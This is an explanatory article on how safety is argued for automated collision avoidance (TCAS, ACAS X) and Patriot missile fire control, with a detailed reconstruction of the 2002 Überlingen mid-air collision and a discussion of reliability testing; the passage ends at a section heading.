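# Automated air traffic control and guided missiles: how safety is assured when machines decide in seconds

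## What is automated and how its safety is shown

Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart and traffic moving. Controllers on the ground watch radar displays and give pilots instructions by radio. Computers plan the day's traffic, warn of conflicts and, in the last seconds before a possible collision, issue instructions to climb or descend directly to pilots. A guided missile is a weapon that steers itself, or is steered by a ground station, after launch. Air-defence missiles, which shoot down aircraft and other missiles, are part of a system of radars, computers, launchers and crews.

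Automated air traffic control and guided missiles both rely on software to make judgements that a person has minutes, and often only seconds, to check. Although the first is meant to prevent collisions and the second to cause them, a wrong judgement in either can kill everyone aboard an aircraft.

### From the flight plan to the last thirty seconds

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, divides collision prevention into three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance.

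The strategic layer deals mostly with traffic that has not yet taken off. Designers lay out the airspace to prevent many conflicts. In an example from Katz, Moss and colleagues' *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Flow planners then compare the flights airlines want with the capacity of each airport and block of airspace. They do this first for whole seasons of schedules, then for the demand they expect, and finally on the day, when weather or a closed runway disrupts the plan. A planner who misjudges demand usually has hours to correct the mistake.

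A controller keeps each pair of aircraft in flight apart by at least a separation minimum, the least distance the rules allow, for example 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The controller works minutes ahead, telling pilots to turn or hold an altitude. A program in the control centre, short-term conflict alert, projects the flights a minute or two ahead and warns the controller when a pair looks likely to break the minimum. *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters*, from the European air traffic research partnership SESAR Joint Undertaking, describes a version that also reads data from the aircraft, such as the altitude the crew has selected. This makes the program less likely to raise an alarm over an aircraft that is about to level off.

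If all this fails, the last resort on large airliners is an onboard system called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio sets that automatically reply with identity and altitude. TCAS uses the replies to build a track of each aircraft, a running estimate of its position and speed. It first gives a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend or level off.

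The trigger is time, not distance. In its simplest form, as EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air navigation organisation, sets it out, the calculation is

time to closest approach = range ÷ closing speed.

Two jets flying head-on at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. At high altitude TCAS uses a threshold of 35 seconds, so it issues a resolution advisory when the jets are about 9.3 miles apart. The controller's display still shows legal separation at that moment, but the jets lose it 16 seconds later. The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, reminds pilots that controllers' separation standards differ from the miss distances that trigger an advisory. Closer to the ground the threshold shrinks to 15 seconds, and the five seconds the logic allows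 pilots to react take up a third of it. Below about 1,000 feet TCAS gives no resolution advisories at all.

### From detection to impact

An air-defence engagement also begins with a radar tracking an object, which a person or machine must then identify. One aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An aircraft that does not answer is not necessarily hostile, since it may be an airliner, which cannot reply to military codes, or a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed. The object's speed, height and past course also help to identify it.

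*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) gives rough times for each step in using Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system against aircraft and missiles. Detection takes about 20 seconds, with help from airborne radar and other sensors. The tactical control officer, who decides whether to engage, then needs 10 to 60 seconds to confirm the launch, see where an incoming missile would fall and identify the target. Choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes another 20 seconds. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, compared with a flight time of three to four minutes for the Iraqi Al Samoud missile. These figures come from a university course presentation that drew on an Army manual, press reports and lecture notes, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude.

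After launch, different automation takes over. Some missiles follow steering commands from a ground radar. Others carry a seeker, a sensor in the nose that homes on the target's heat or on radar energy reflected from it. Many combine the two methods. A safety device keeps the warhead unarmed until the missile has accelerated at launch and travelled clear of the launcher. A fuze then detonates the warhead when the missile hits the target or comes close to it.

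Fire-control automation affects the decision to shoot and the choice of target, while guidance only steers the missile to that target. Confusing the two makes arguments about "autonomous" missiles hard to follow. A missile with flawless guidance will destroy a friendly aircraft if fire control has assigned it the wrong track, and better guidance makes that mistake more deadly.

The times below for TCAS come from EUROCONTROL and those for Patriot from Bertuccelli.

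| Step | Who or what decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Flow planning | Planners, with forecasting software | Hours or longer |
| Controller's instruction | Controller | Minutes |
| Short-term conflict alert | Software warns, controller decides | A minute or two |
| Traffic advisory | Software warns, pilots look out | 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach |
| Resolution advisory | Software picks the manoeuvre, pilots fly it | 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach |
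| Patriot: detection and tracking | Radar and software | About 20 seconds |
| Patriot: identification and decision to fire | Officer in semi-automatic mode, software in automatic mode | 10 to 60 seconds for a crew |
| Patriot: launcher selection and data loading | Crew and fire-control computer | About 20 seconds |
| Guidance in flight | Missile, often with a ground radar | Until impact |
| Fuzing | Device in the missile | A fraction of a second |

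### Who can stop the machine

Three phrases describe the person's place in such a chain. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene, either because the design doesn't allow it or because there is no time. Patriot can run in either of the first two ways. In semi-automatic mode, it engages a target only if the crew approves. In automatic mode, it engages without waiting for the crew, who can override it. In both modes, the human is out of the loop during the missile's last second of flight.

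TCAS fits this scheme badly. Formally the pilots are in the loop, because on most aircraft nothing happens until they move the controls. But the protection depends on them following the order promptly, and five seconds is too short for them to work out the geometry themselves. So these terms describe who has control, but not whether that person knows enough, soon enough, to use it well. The person may also simply go along with the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Europe's aviation safety agency uses a finer scale for machine learning, which grades systems by how much authority passes from people to software.

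### False alarms and missed detections

Software that sorts threats from harmless objects can make two kinds of error. It can treat a harmless object as a threat (a false alarm) or fail to treat a real threat as one (a missed detection). If the sensors and logic stay the same, moving the alarm threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

In air traffic, a missed detection can lead to the loss of two aircraft. A single false alarm does less harm, perhaps a needless climb of a few hundred feet and a surprised controller, but the harm adds up. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built collision-avoidance equipment that worked properly in staged encounters. According to EUROCONTROL, however, in ordinary airline flying it would have sounded so many unnecessary alarms in the dense traffic around airports that crews would have lost faith in it. TCAS has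 a milder form of the same problem. It assumes that the two aircraft are on a collision course, so it may order an unnecessary avoidance manoeuvre when they are not.

Ground-based alerts involve the same choice. EUROCONTROL's *Model-based performance evaluation of STCA operations* (2010) compared settings meant mainly to prevent collisions with settings also meant to protect the separation minimum. Both kinds gave similar numbers of alerts in the most severe encounters, and the collision-focused settings gave far fewer in mild ones. However, those settings give controllers less warning if they want to preserve the separation minimum. Every setting in the study produced some alerts where no loss of separation followed.

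In air defence both errors kill. Bertuccelli put the cost of failing to launch at possibly thousands of deaths, and the cost of hitting a friendly aircraft at fewer than ten. Suppose a crew cared only about the expected number of deaths. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, M the deaths if the crew wrongly holds fire, and F the deaths if it wrongly shoots. Shooting then costs fewer expected lives whenever

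p > F ÷ (F + M).

With F = 10 and M = 1,000, the threshold is about 1%, so by the formula the crew should fire even at a track that is 98% likely to be friendly. This disturbing result partly explains why a military might accept a setting that shoots readily. If the friend is an airliner with 300 people aboard, the threshold rises to 23%. The formula is greatly simplified. It leaves out the law, and it assumes that the interceptor hits and that someone knows p. Bertuccelli doubted that the standard theory of detection errors describes Patriot crews, because it doesn't account for time pressure and because the crews did not seem to change their threshold or lose trust after false targets appeared.

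### The argument for safety

Before such a system enters service, somebody has to argue that it is safe enough. In European civil aviation, that argument ends in certification. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, gives the legal definition of certification as a formal recognition, after an assessment, that a product, organisation or person complies with the applicable requirements.

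Safety assurance usually starts with hazard analysis. Engineers list what could go wrong, grade each hazard by severity and likelihood, and require the worst outcomes to be the rarest. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the customary limit is about one in a billion flight hours. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could produce it, while failure modes and effects analysis starts with each component failure and traces its consequences. Lanzi and colleagues object that these methods suit components that break but cope poorly with procedures, feedback and human performance. That gap is serious here because people can die even when every component works, as when a radar tracks an aircraft correctly but the crew misidentifies it.

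A target level of safety is the highest accident rate that a regulator or operator accepts for a system. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) held that the separation layer must reach its required level without any credit for collision-avoidance equipment, which is the last layer of protection. Some people had wanted to justify the cost of that equipment by letting aircraft fly closer together, which would have used up the last layer's safety margin before it was needed. ICAO also required that the last layer not depend on the components that provide separation.

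The independence is only partial. TCAS finds other aircraft through the same transponders that supply controllers' radar with identity and altitude. If an aircraft's transponder stops reporting altitude, the controller loses that information, and TCAS on other aircraft can no longer give resolution advisories against that aircraft. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables both a system and its backup.

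Software needs its own treatment because it does not wear out; its faults are present from the start and appear when a particular input triggers them. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, therefore assigns each program an assurance level according to the harm its failure could do. Higher levels require more review, more testing and better records. US weapons programmes also grade software by how much control it has over a hazard. An assurance level describes how carefully people built and checked a program and is not based on a measured failure rate.

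All of this can go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be "this alerting program is safe for this control centre". Narrower claims support it, and analyses, test results and records support those narrower claims. An assurance case holds only within the operational domain, the conditions in which the developers have shown that the system works and the regulator lets people use it.

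### Three billion hours

It would be simpler to run the system and count the failures. For a requirement of one failure in a billion hours this is hopeless, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through it clean:

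e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

If λ is one in a billion, T is about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years for a single copy of the software. Katz and colleagues count more than 75 million flight hours a year for the world's jet airliners combined. To reach T, all of them would have to carry the software for 40 years without a failure or a change to the code.

Testing can show that software meets a modest reliability target. Thomas (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, estimates that it takes about 200 days of testing to show a rate of no more than one failure in 1,000 hours with 99% confidence. This holds only if the test conditions resemble real use closely enough and the testers notice every failure. If the developers change the software, they must test it again unless they can prove that the change does not affect reliability. Littlewood and Wright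 consider how long the next failure-free run must be when a test reveals a fault and the developers fix it.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways around the problem and found none that worked. If the requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, testing ten copies at once would still mean waiting about 114,000 years, on average, for the first failure. Extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program doesn't help either. They fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment, and for one program it implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Separate teams could write separate versions that vote, but the reliability calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently,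 and testing cannot confirm that at such low failure rates either.

Much of the safety argument therefore has to rely on design analysis and evidence about the development process, but there is no accepted way to convert a thorough review into a failure rate.

Air traffic at least has a very large operating record against which to check the argument. Katz and colleagues estimate the present risk for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. But collisions are now so rare that a rise in risk could take years to detect. At 75 million flight hours a year, that rate means one collision in roughly nine years, and about a third of decades would have none by chance. If the risk doubled, there would still be a one-in-ten chance of a decade without a collision. Aviation authorities therefore collect reports of lesser events,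 such as lost separation and resolution advisories, which happen often enough to count. EUROCONTROL, for instance, charts how pilots are complying with an advisory 8 or 12 seconds after it begins.

Missile programmes have no such record. Each live firing uses up a missile and often a target, so there are few firings. Twenty firings without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the chance of failure per shot is below about 14%. They would show even less about identification, since everybody on a test range knows which object is the target. Simulators can supply more repetitions, but only of situations that somebody anticipated. Patriot's operators sometimes saw false targets on their displays, and according to Bertuccelli the simulators did not train them for this.

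## The Überlingen collision of 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died: 69 in the Tupolev, most of them children, and the freighter's two pilots. Both aircraft carried working TCAS equipment. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, it ordered the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew followed a controller in Zurich who had just told them to descend.

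*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the collision from the flight recorders, the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer, and Zurich's radar and radio recordings.

### How two aircraft agree on opposite orders

TCAS II, the type that gives resolution advisories, sends queries about once a second. It calculates distance from the delay before each reply and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna. In busy airspace the replies overlap, so TCAS separates them into small groups. According to a booklet on TCAS II from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it first sends a weak query that only some transponders pick up, then repeats it at increasing power while suppressing most of the transponders that have already answered.

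At airliners' cruising altitudes, a resolution advisory requires both a time to closest approach below the 35-second threshold and an altitude difference that is, or soon will be, under 700 feet. TCAS estimates the time by dividing range by closing speed, which fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots would have three minutes by that formula, but a slight turn could bring them together at once. TCAS therefore also has a minimum range, 1.1 nautical miles at cruising altitude, inside which the time threshold no longer applies.

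To choose an order, TCAS projects the other aircraft's path and compares a climb with a descent. It assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates gently, at a quarter of g, to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can achieve the target separation (600 feet at these heights) without doing so.

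The two computers also have to avoid choosing the same direction. When one selects a climb, it sends a message every second that restricts the other to downward orders. Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly earlier, and the other then selects the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same instant, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice.

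The figures from Überlingen show the calculation at work. When the resolution advisories came, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at 718 knots, the speed that BFU derived from the TCAS data:

7.11 ÷ 718 × 3,600 ≈ 35.6 seconds.

The Boeing and the Tupolev were both flying at about 36,000 feet, with the Boeing perhaps 50 feet lower, so the Boeing received the order to descend and the Tupolev the order to climb. They collided 36 seconds later.

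If both crews had responded as the designers assumed, they would have taken five seconds to react and three more to build up vertical speed, leaving about 28 seconds at 25 feet per second. Each aircraft would have climbed or descended roughly 740 feet, and they would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart. If only one crew had obeyed and the other had flown level, the gap would still have exceeded the 600-foot target. The protection fails when both aircraft climb or both descend. Simulations that EUROCONTROL ran for the investigation confirmed that the first orders would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

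### The last fifty seconds

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory; co-pilot is away from his seat | |
| 43 | | | Controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS orders a descent; the captain starts down about two seconds later | Controller's message ends |
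| 33 | Co-pilot: "It says climb." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." | | |
| 32 | | | Audible conflict alert sounds; nobody hears it |
| 30 | Pilot pulls back and the descent stops steepening | | |
| 29 | Instructor acknowledges the new call | | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 27 | Pilot pushes forward again | Co-pilot: "Traffic right there" | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a steeper descent and the captain complies | |
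| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Controller does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS orders a steeper climb; the descent continues | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display well over a minute before the traffic advisory. The BFU thinks the advisory led them to expect a manoeuvre, so the controller's order to descend made sense to them. The instructor, who was in command, passed the order on before the controller had finished speaking. When TCAS ordered a climb, the nose was already going down. The co-pilot objected, but he was sitting behind the others and had no official duty on that flight. The controller's second call ended the discussion. In that call, the controller also said the traffic was at two o'clock, to the right, when the Boeing was at ten o'clock, to the left.

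The crew could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its altitude on a dark night with no visible horizon. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

TCAS could also have reversed its orders, telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, allowed a reversal only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first order, at least four seconds remained before the collision, and the aircraft that would be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The designers set these limits because pilots might stop trusting TCAS if its orders kept changing. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending at almost the same height. The Tupolev had dropped slightly below the Boeing, but the Boeing's crew closed the gap when they obeyed the order to descend faster, which contributed to the collision. The conditions for a reversal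 never arose.

### One controller, two desks

Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, twenty minutes before the collision. Managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had for years tolerated one controller resting during the night shift. The remaining controller was doing the planning, the radar control and some of the supervisor's work. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen on a separate frequency, which meant rolling his chair to a neighbouring desk.

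Technicians were also changing the airspace sector layout in the computers that night. The work put the radar into a fallback mode that removed the visual short-term conflict alert, which normally appears two minutes before a predicted loss of separation. It also shut down the main telephone lines. The backup telephone had a fault, and the controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on it. This was a common-mode failure, since one maintenance job had removed both his warning and neighbouring controllers' means of warning him. The colleague who might have noticed was already in the lounge. Neither controller had read the notices about the work, but BFU considered this fairly unimportant because the notices did not explain which equipment it would disable.

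Controllers in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, received a conflict alert 128 seconds before the collision and called Zurich eleven times without success. The BFU calculated that the Tupolev had to receive its order to descend at least 103 seconds before the collision to preserve the legally required 1,000 feet of separation. The Zurich controller gave the order a minute after that deadline. Even with working phone lines, the two centres would have had 25 seconds between the Karlsruhe alert and the deadline to talk and act, though a later call might still have prevented the collision.

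The controller could not see that his order contradicted TCAS. The equipment on board could transmit TCAS orders to the ground, but nobody had yet activated that link, so he depended on a radio call from a pilot. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS order 23 seconds after receiving it, when the busy channel allowed, and by then he had turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing descending until eight seconds before the collision. An automatic report might have stopped him from repeating his instruction, but he would have had only seven seconds to notice it. It could not have prevented the first instruction, which he began before TCAS had ordered anything.

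### Whose order comes first

The rules in force that night were inconsistent about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two disagreed. An ICAO technical annex warned pilots against manoeuvring opposite to a resolution advisory. ICAO's operating procedures, which pilots were more likely to consult, described the advisories as assistance and left the action to the captain's "best judgement". The manufacturer called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS and recommended following a TCAS climb order, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The Tupolev's crew had taken TCAS courses but had never practised using it in a simulator.

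The BFU therefore named the controller's late instruction and the crew's descent against their TCAS order as the immediate causes. It listed the contradictory rules and Skyguide's management among the systemic causes. It considered immediate obedience to TCAS the only procedure compatible with the system's design. Checking an order with a controller may use up the time the manoeuvre needs, and disobeying it also defeats the other aircraft's manoeuvre.

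Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, conflicting orders had nearly caused a collision in Japan. A trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant a DC-10. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. It was daylight, and the 747's captain saw the other jet in time to dive beneath it. The aircraft missed each other by roughly 135 metres, and about 100 people in the 747 were injured. The conflict between orders was almost the same at Überlingen, but the crews there could not judge each other's height by eye. Japan's investigators published their report in July 2002, days after the German collision.

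Since November 2003, ICAO procedures have said that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

Changing the software took longer. European engineers had developed a better reversal rule before the accident, and EUROCONTROL's simulation showed that it would have reversed the orders at Überlingen and given enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed the new order. Engineers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the FAA evaluated a revised proposal from 2004 in simulations built to find the limits of the logic (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). The standard for version 7.1 followed in June 2008, six years after the collision. Version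 7.1 can reverse the orders when it detects that two aircraft are both climbing or both descending with little vertical distance between them.

Version 7.1 also replaced the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old order always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but pilots kept misunderstanding it, and some crews did the opposite. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, European airspace now requires this version. Version 7.1 still follows rules that people wrote and patched, whereas the designers of its successor, ACAS X, use optimisation to compute the choice of manoeuvre.

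Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, FlightGlobal reported in *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. When the report came out in May 2004, the Swiss Federal Council acknowledged errors in Switzerland and announced that the Swiss president had apologised to Russia (*Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident*, 2004). A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed the controller that February.

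In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of eight Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee received a fine. Skyguide, Switzerland and Germany compensated victims' families. A court in Konstanz had held in 2006 that Germany was liable to the Tupolev's operator, Bashkirian Airlines, for Skyguide's errors in German airspace. Germany appealed, and the parties later settled.

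### Should the autopilot obey?

The rule that pilots must obey TCAS works only if they comply. According to the FAA, before version 7.0 pilots ignored most initial orders to reverse direction, such as an order to climb while they were descending, so the designers made such orders rarer. In 2007 James Kuchar and Ann Drumm, two engineers who worked on TCAS, reported from radar recordings around Boston that only 13% of responses were as quick and strong as the TCAS logic assumes. In 63% of cases the crew moved the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved the wrong way. Some of those crews may have had the other aircraft safely in sight, so the last figure may overstate the danger. It is still very high for a system in which each aircraft's safety depends partly on how the other responds.

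The obvious remedy is to let the autopilot fly the TCAS order. It would start at once, apply the expected force and never follow a controller's instruction instead. The main objection is that a wrong order would then go unchecked. Wrong orders do occur, TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, and an airliner carries no second TCAS computer to compare results with. The FAA booklet cites safety studies in which TCAS caused some near-collisions, although it cut the total by more than 90 percent.

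How much the pilot's check is worth depends on how often it goes wrong. Let q be the share of orders that are harmful, d the chance that a crew recognises and rejects a harmful one, and r the chance that it rejects a good one. If both mistakes are equally costly, leaving the decision to the crew helps only when

q × d > (1 − q) × r.

If one order in a thousand were harmful and crews caught every one, they would still do more harm than good by rejecting more than about one good order in a thousand. Nobody knows q precisely, and the two mistakes are not equally dangerous in every encounter. But the Boston figures suggest that r is far above that level, even if most of the wrong-way responses were harmless.

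BFU reached a similar view. It accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but observed that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS provides. That was true at Überlingen, but it is less true by day, when a crew may see the other aircraft clearly, or when a climb would stall the aircraft. A human veto is worth keeping for these cases.

Since 2009, Airbus has offered a compromise, first on the A380, in which the autopilot flies the resolution advisory but the pilots can disconnect it. The pilots then supervise the manoeuvre (on the loop) instead of flying it themselves (in the loop). Such an autopilot would probably have prevented the Überlingen collision if the Tupolev had been fitted with it and the crew had left it engaged. Fitting it only to the Boeing would have changed nothing, because that crew was already following its TCAS advisory.

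## ACAS X: collision avoidance computed by optimisation

ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, replaces most of the hand-written rules with a table of numbers. Engineers model how aircraft and pilots behave and assign a penalty to each bad outcome. Before any flight, a computer works out which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, so the equipment on board only has to look it up.

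MIT Lincoln Laboratory began developing the method behind ACAS X for the FAA in about 2009. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (2011), Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos argued that it is much easier to model aircraft and state what a system should achieve than to write rules that work in every encounter. TCAS projects only the most likely path of each aircraft, so its designers had to keep adding rules for pilots and aircraft that deviate from it. Planning for the worst possible path would cause too many alarms. ACAS X considers all the modelled paths, weighted by probability.

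TCAS also issues many unnecessary advisories. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports, based on more than four years of US monitoring, that about half of all resolution advisories came from one ordinary situation, in which two aircraft fly level in clear weather, 500 feet apart vertically.

### The decision as a calculation

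The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the probability of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken. Its four parts are states, actions, a model of motion, and penalties.

Katz and colleagues describe the state in the airliner version as five quantities: the altitude difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the advisory already in force. A vertical manoeuvre cannot change the horizontal geometry, so the designers reduced that geometry to the time value, which keeps the table small. The actions are 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need do nothing.

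In the motion model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones. The pilot's response also has a random delay, whereas TCAS assumes a delay of five seconds. The optimisation assigns a large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer then solves this equation for every state s and action a:

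Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′).

Q is the total expected cost of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum is over all possible next states. The minimum is the expected cost of the best action a′ in each of those states. The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards.

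A small example with invented numbers shows one step of the calculation. Suppose altitude is divided into levels, and the aircraft collide if they are on the same level when time runs out. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 100 for each second of a climb or descend order. After a climb order, the aircraft rises one level with probability 0.8, and two levels or none with probability 0.1 each. Without an order, it stays on its level with probability 0.6 and drifts one level up or down with probability 0.2 each.

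With one second left and both aircraft on the same level, the costs are:

- no order: 0.6 × 1,000 = 600
- climb: 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 200.

A climb (or, by symmetry, a descent) is better, so this state has a penalty of 200. If the aircraft is one level above the other, giving no order has a penalty of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 and ordering a climb has a penalty of 100, so the state's penalty is 100. If the aircraft is two levels above, no order is needed and the penalty is zero.

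These values are enough to work out the best action with two seconds left and both aircraft on the same level:

- no order: 0.6 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 160
- climb: 100 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 200.

When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be better to wait before alerting the pilots. The aircraft may drift apart by themselves, and a second later it will be clearer whether to climb or descend. The optimised logic that Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted delays the alert in this situation, which appears as a notch in the plot. The notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay.

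The result depends on the costs. If an order cost 10 instead of 100, the same steps would give 70 for waiting and 29 for climbing, so the aircraft should climb at once.

The real problem may need as many as 10 million states. In 2012 an ordinary desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

### Looking up the answer in flight

The table is calculated as if the state were known exactly, which it never is in flight. Once a second, the tracking software therefore lists possible states and the probability of each. The equipment weights the table's penalties by these probabilities and picks the action with the lowest average penalty.

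In the small example, suppose one second is left and the aircraft is equally likely to be one level above or below the other. A climb has a penalty of 100 from above but 900 from below, because it would probably take the aircraft into the other one, so the average is 500. Giving no order has a penalty of 200 in both cases, so the equipment would stay silent. This averaging shortcut assumes the uncertainty disappears after the present decision, which is wrong but makes the lookup very fast.

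ACAS X still uses some hand-written logic. During flight, it adds penalties for requirements that are hard to put in the model, such as avoiding descend orders close to the ground. The designers also kept the messages that two TCAS aircraft use to agree on opposite directions, because ACAS X will operate alongside TCAS for many years. If the other aircraft has sent "do not climb", ACAS X adds a penalty large enough to rule out every climb.

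TCAS allows a reversal only under fixed conditions, which were never met at Überlingen. ACAS X treats a reversal as another action with a penalty, and selects it when every alternative has a higher expected penalty.

### Millions of simulated encounters

Recorded flights contain too few near-collisions, so engineers generate artificial ones from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close together. Researchers built the models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of a model randomly selects the starting positions and speeds, and another moves the aircraft forward second by second. Both parts preserve the links between variables; for example, higher aircraft tend to fly faster. When air traffic control is handling both aircraft, the model generates their paths jointly, because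 a controller's instructions affect both.

The simulations count near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main safety measure is

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system ÷ probability without it.

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference to collision risk, and a higher ratio means it increases the risk. In earlier simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS cut collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a ratio of about 0.125) when one aircraft carried it, and by a factor of about 62 (a ratio of about 0.016) when both carried it and both crews responded.

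Kochenderfer and colleagues ran TCAS and a prototype of ACAS X through the same encounters:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
| Advisories, aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Advisories, aircraft passing 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Advisories, approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

By these ratios, the near-collision risk fell by about 46%. (The article gives 47% in one place and 54% in another, but the 54% looks like the new ratio as a share of the old rather than the reduction.) Total alerts fell by 40% overall and by half around New York.

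The prototype did worse on parallel approaches because the developers had left them out of the model used for optimisation. Aircraft on parallel approaches fly close together on purpose, which is dangerous under a model that assumes random motion. A later variant, ACAS Xo, handles such procedures separately. The improvement elsewhere was large, but the figures are the developers' own and describe an early prototype. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) also reports lower risk and fewer alerts than TCAS, as well as fewer reversals and altitude crossings.

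If near-collisions occur once in a billion encounters, even millions of random encounters will probably contain none. Engineers therefore generate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and give each one less weight in the result. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near-collision. It can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for, but it cannot show that none remain.

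*ACAS X*, published by the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, puts the total simulated flight time at billions of hours. Testing on that scale is needed to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, but simulated hours count as evidence only if the encounter model resembles real traffic.

During development, crews flew 279 scripted encounters in flight tests, and the team used the data to correct both the system and its simulations. A nine-month trial in ordinary US airspace then showed that the traffic advisories and the tracking software needed further changes. These problems had either not appeared in simulation or had seemed too minor there to fix.

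### Proofs about the table

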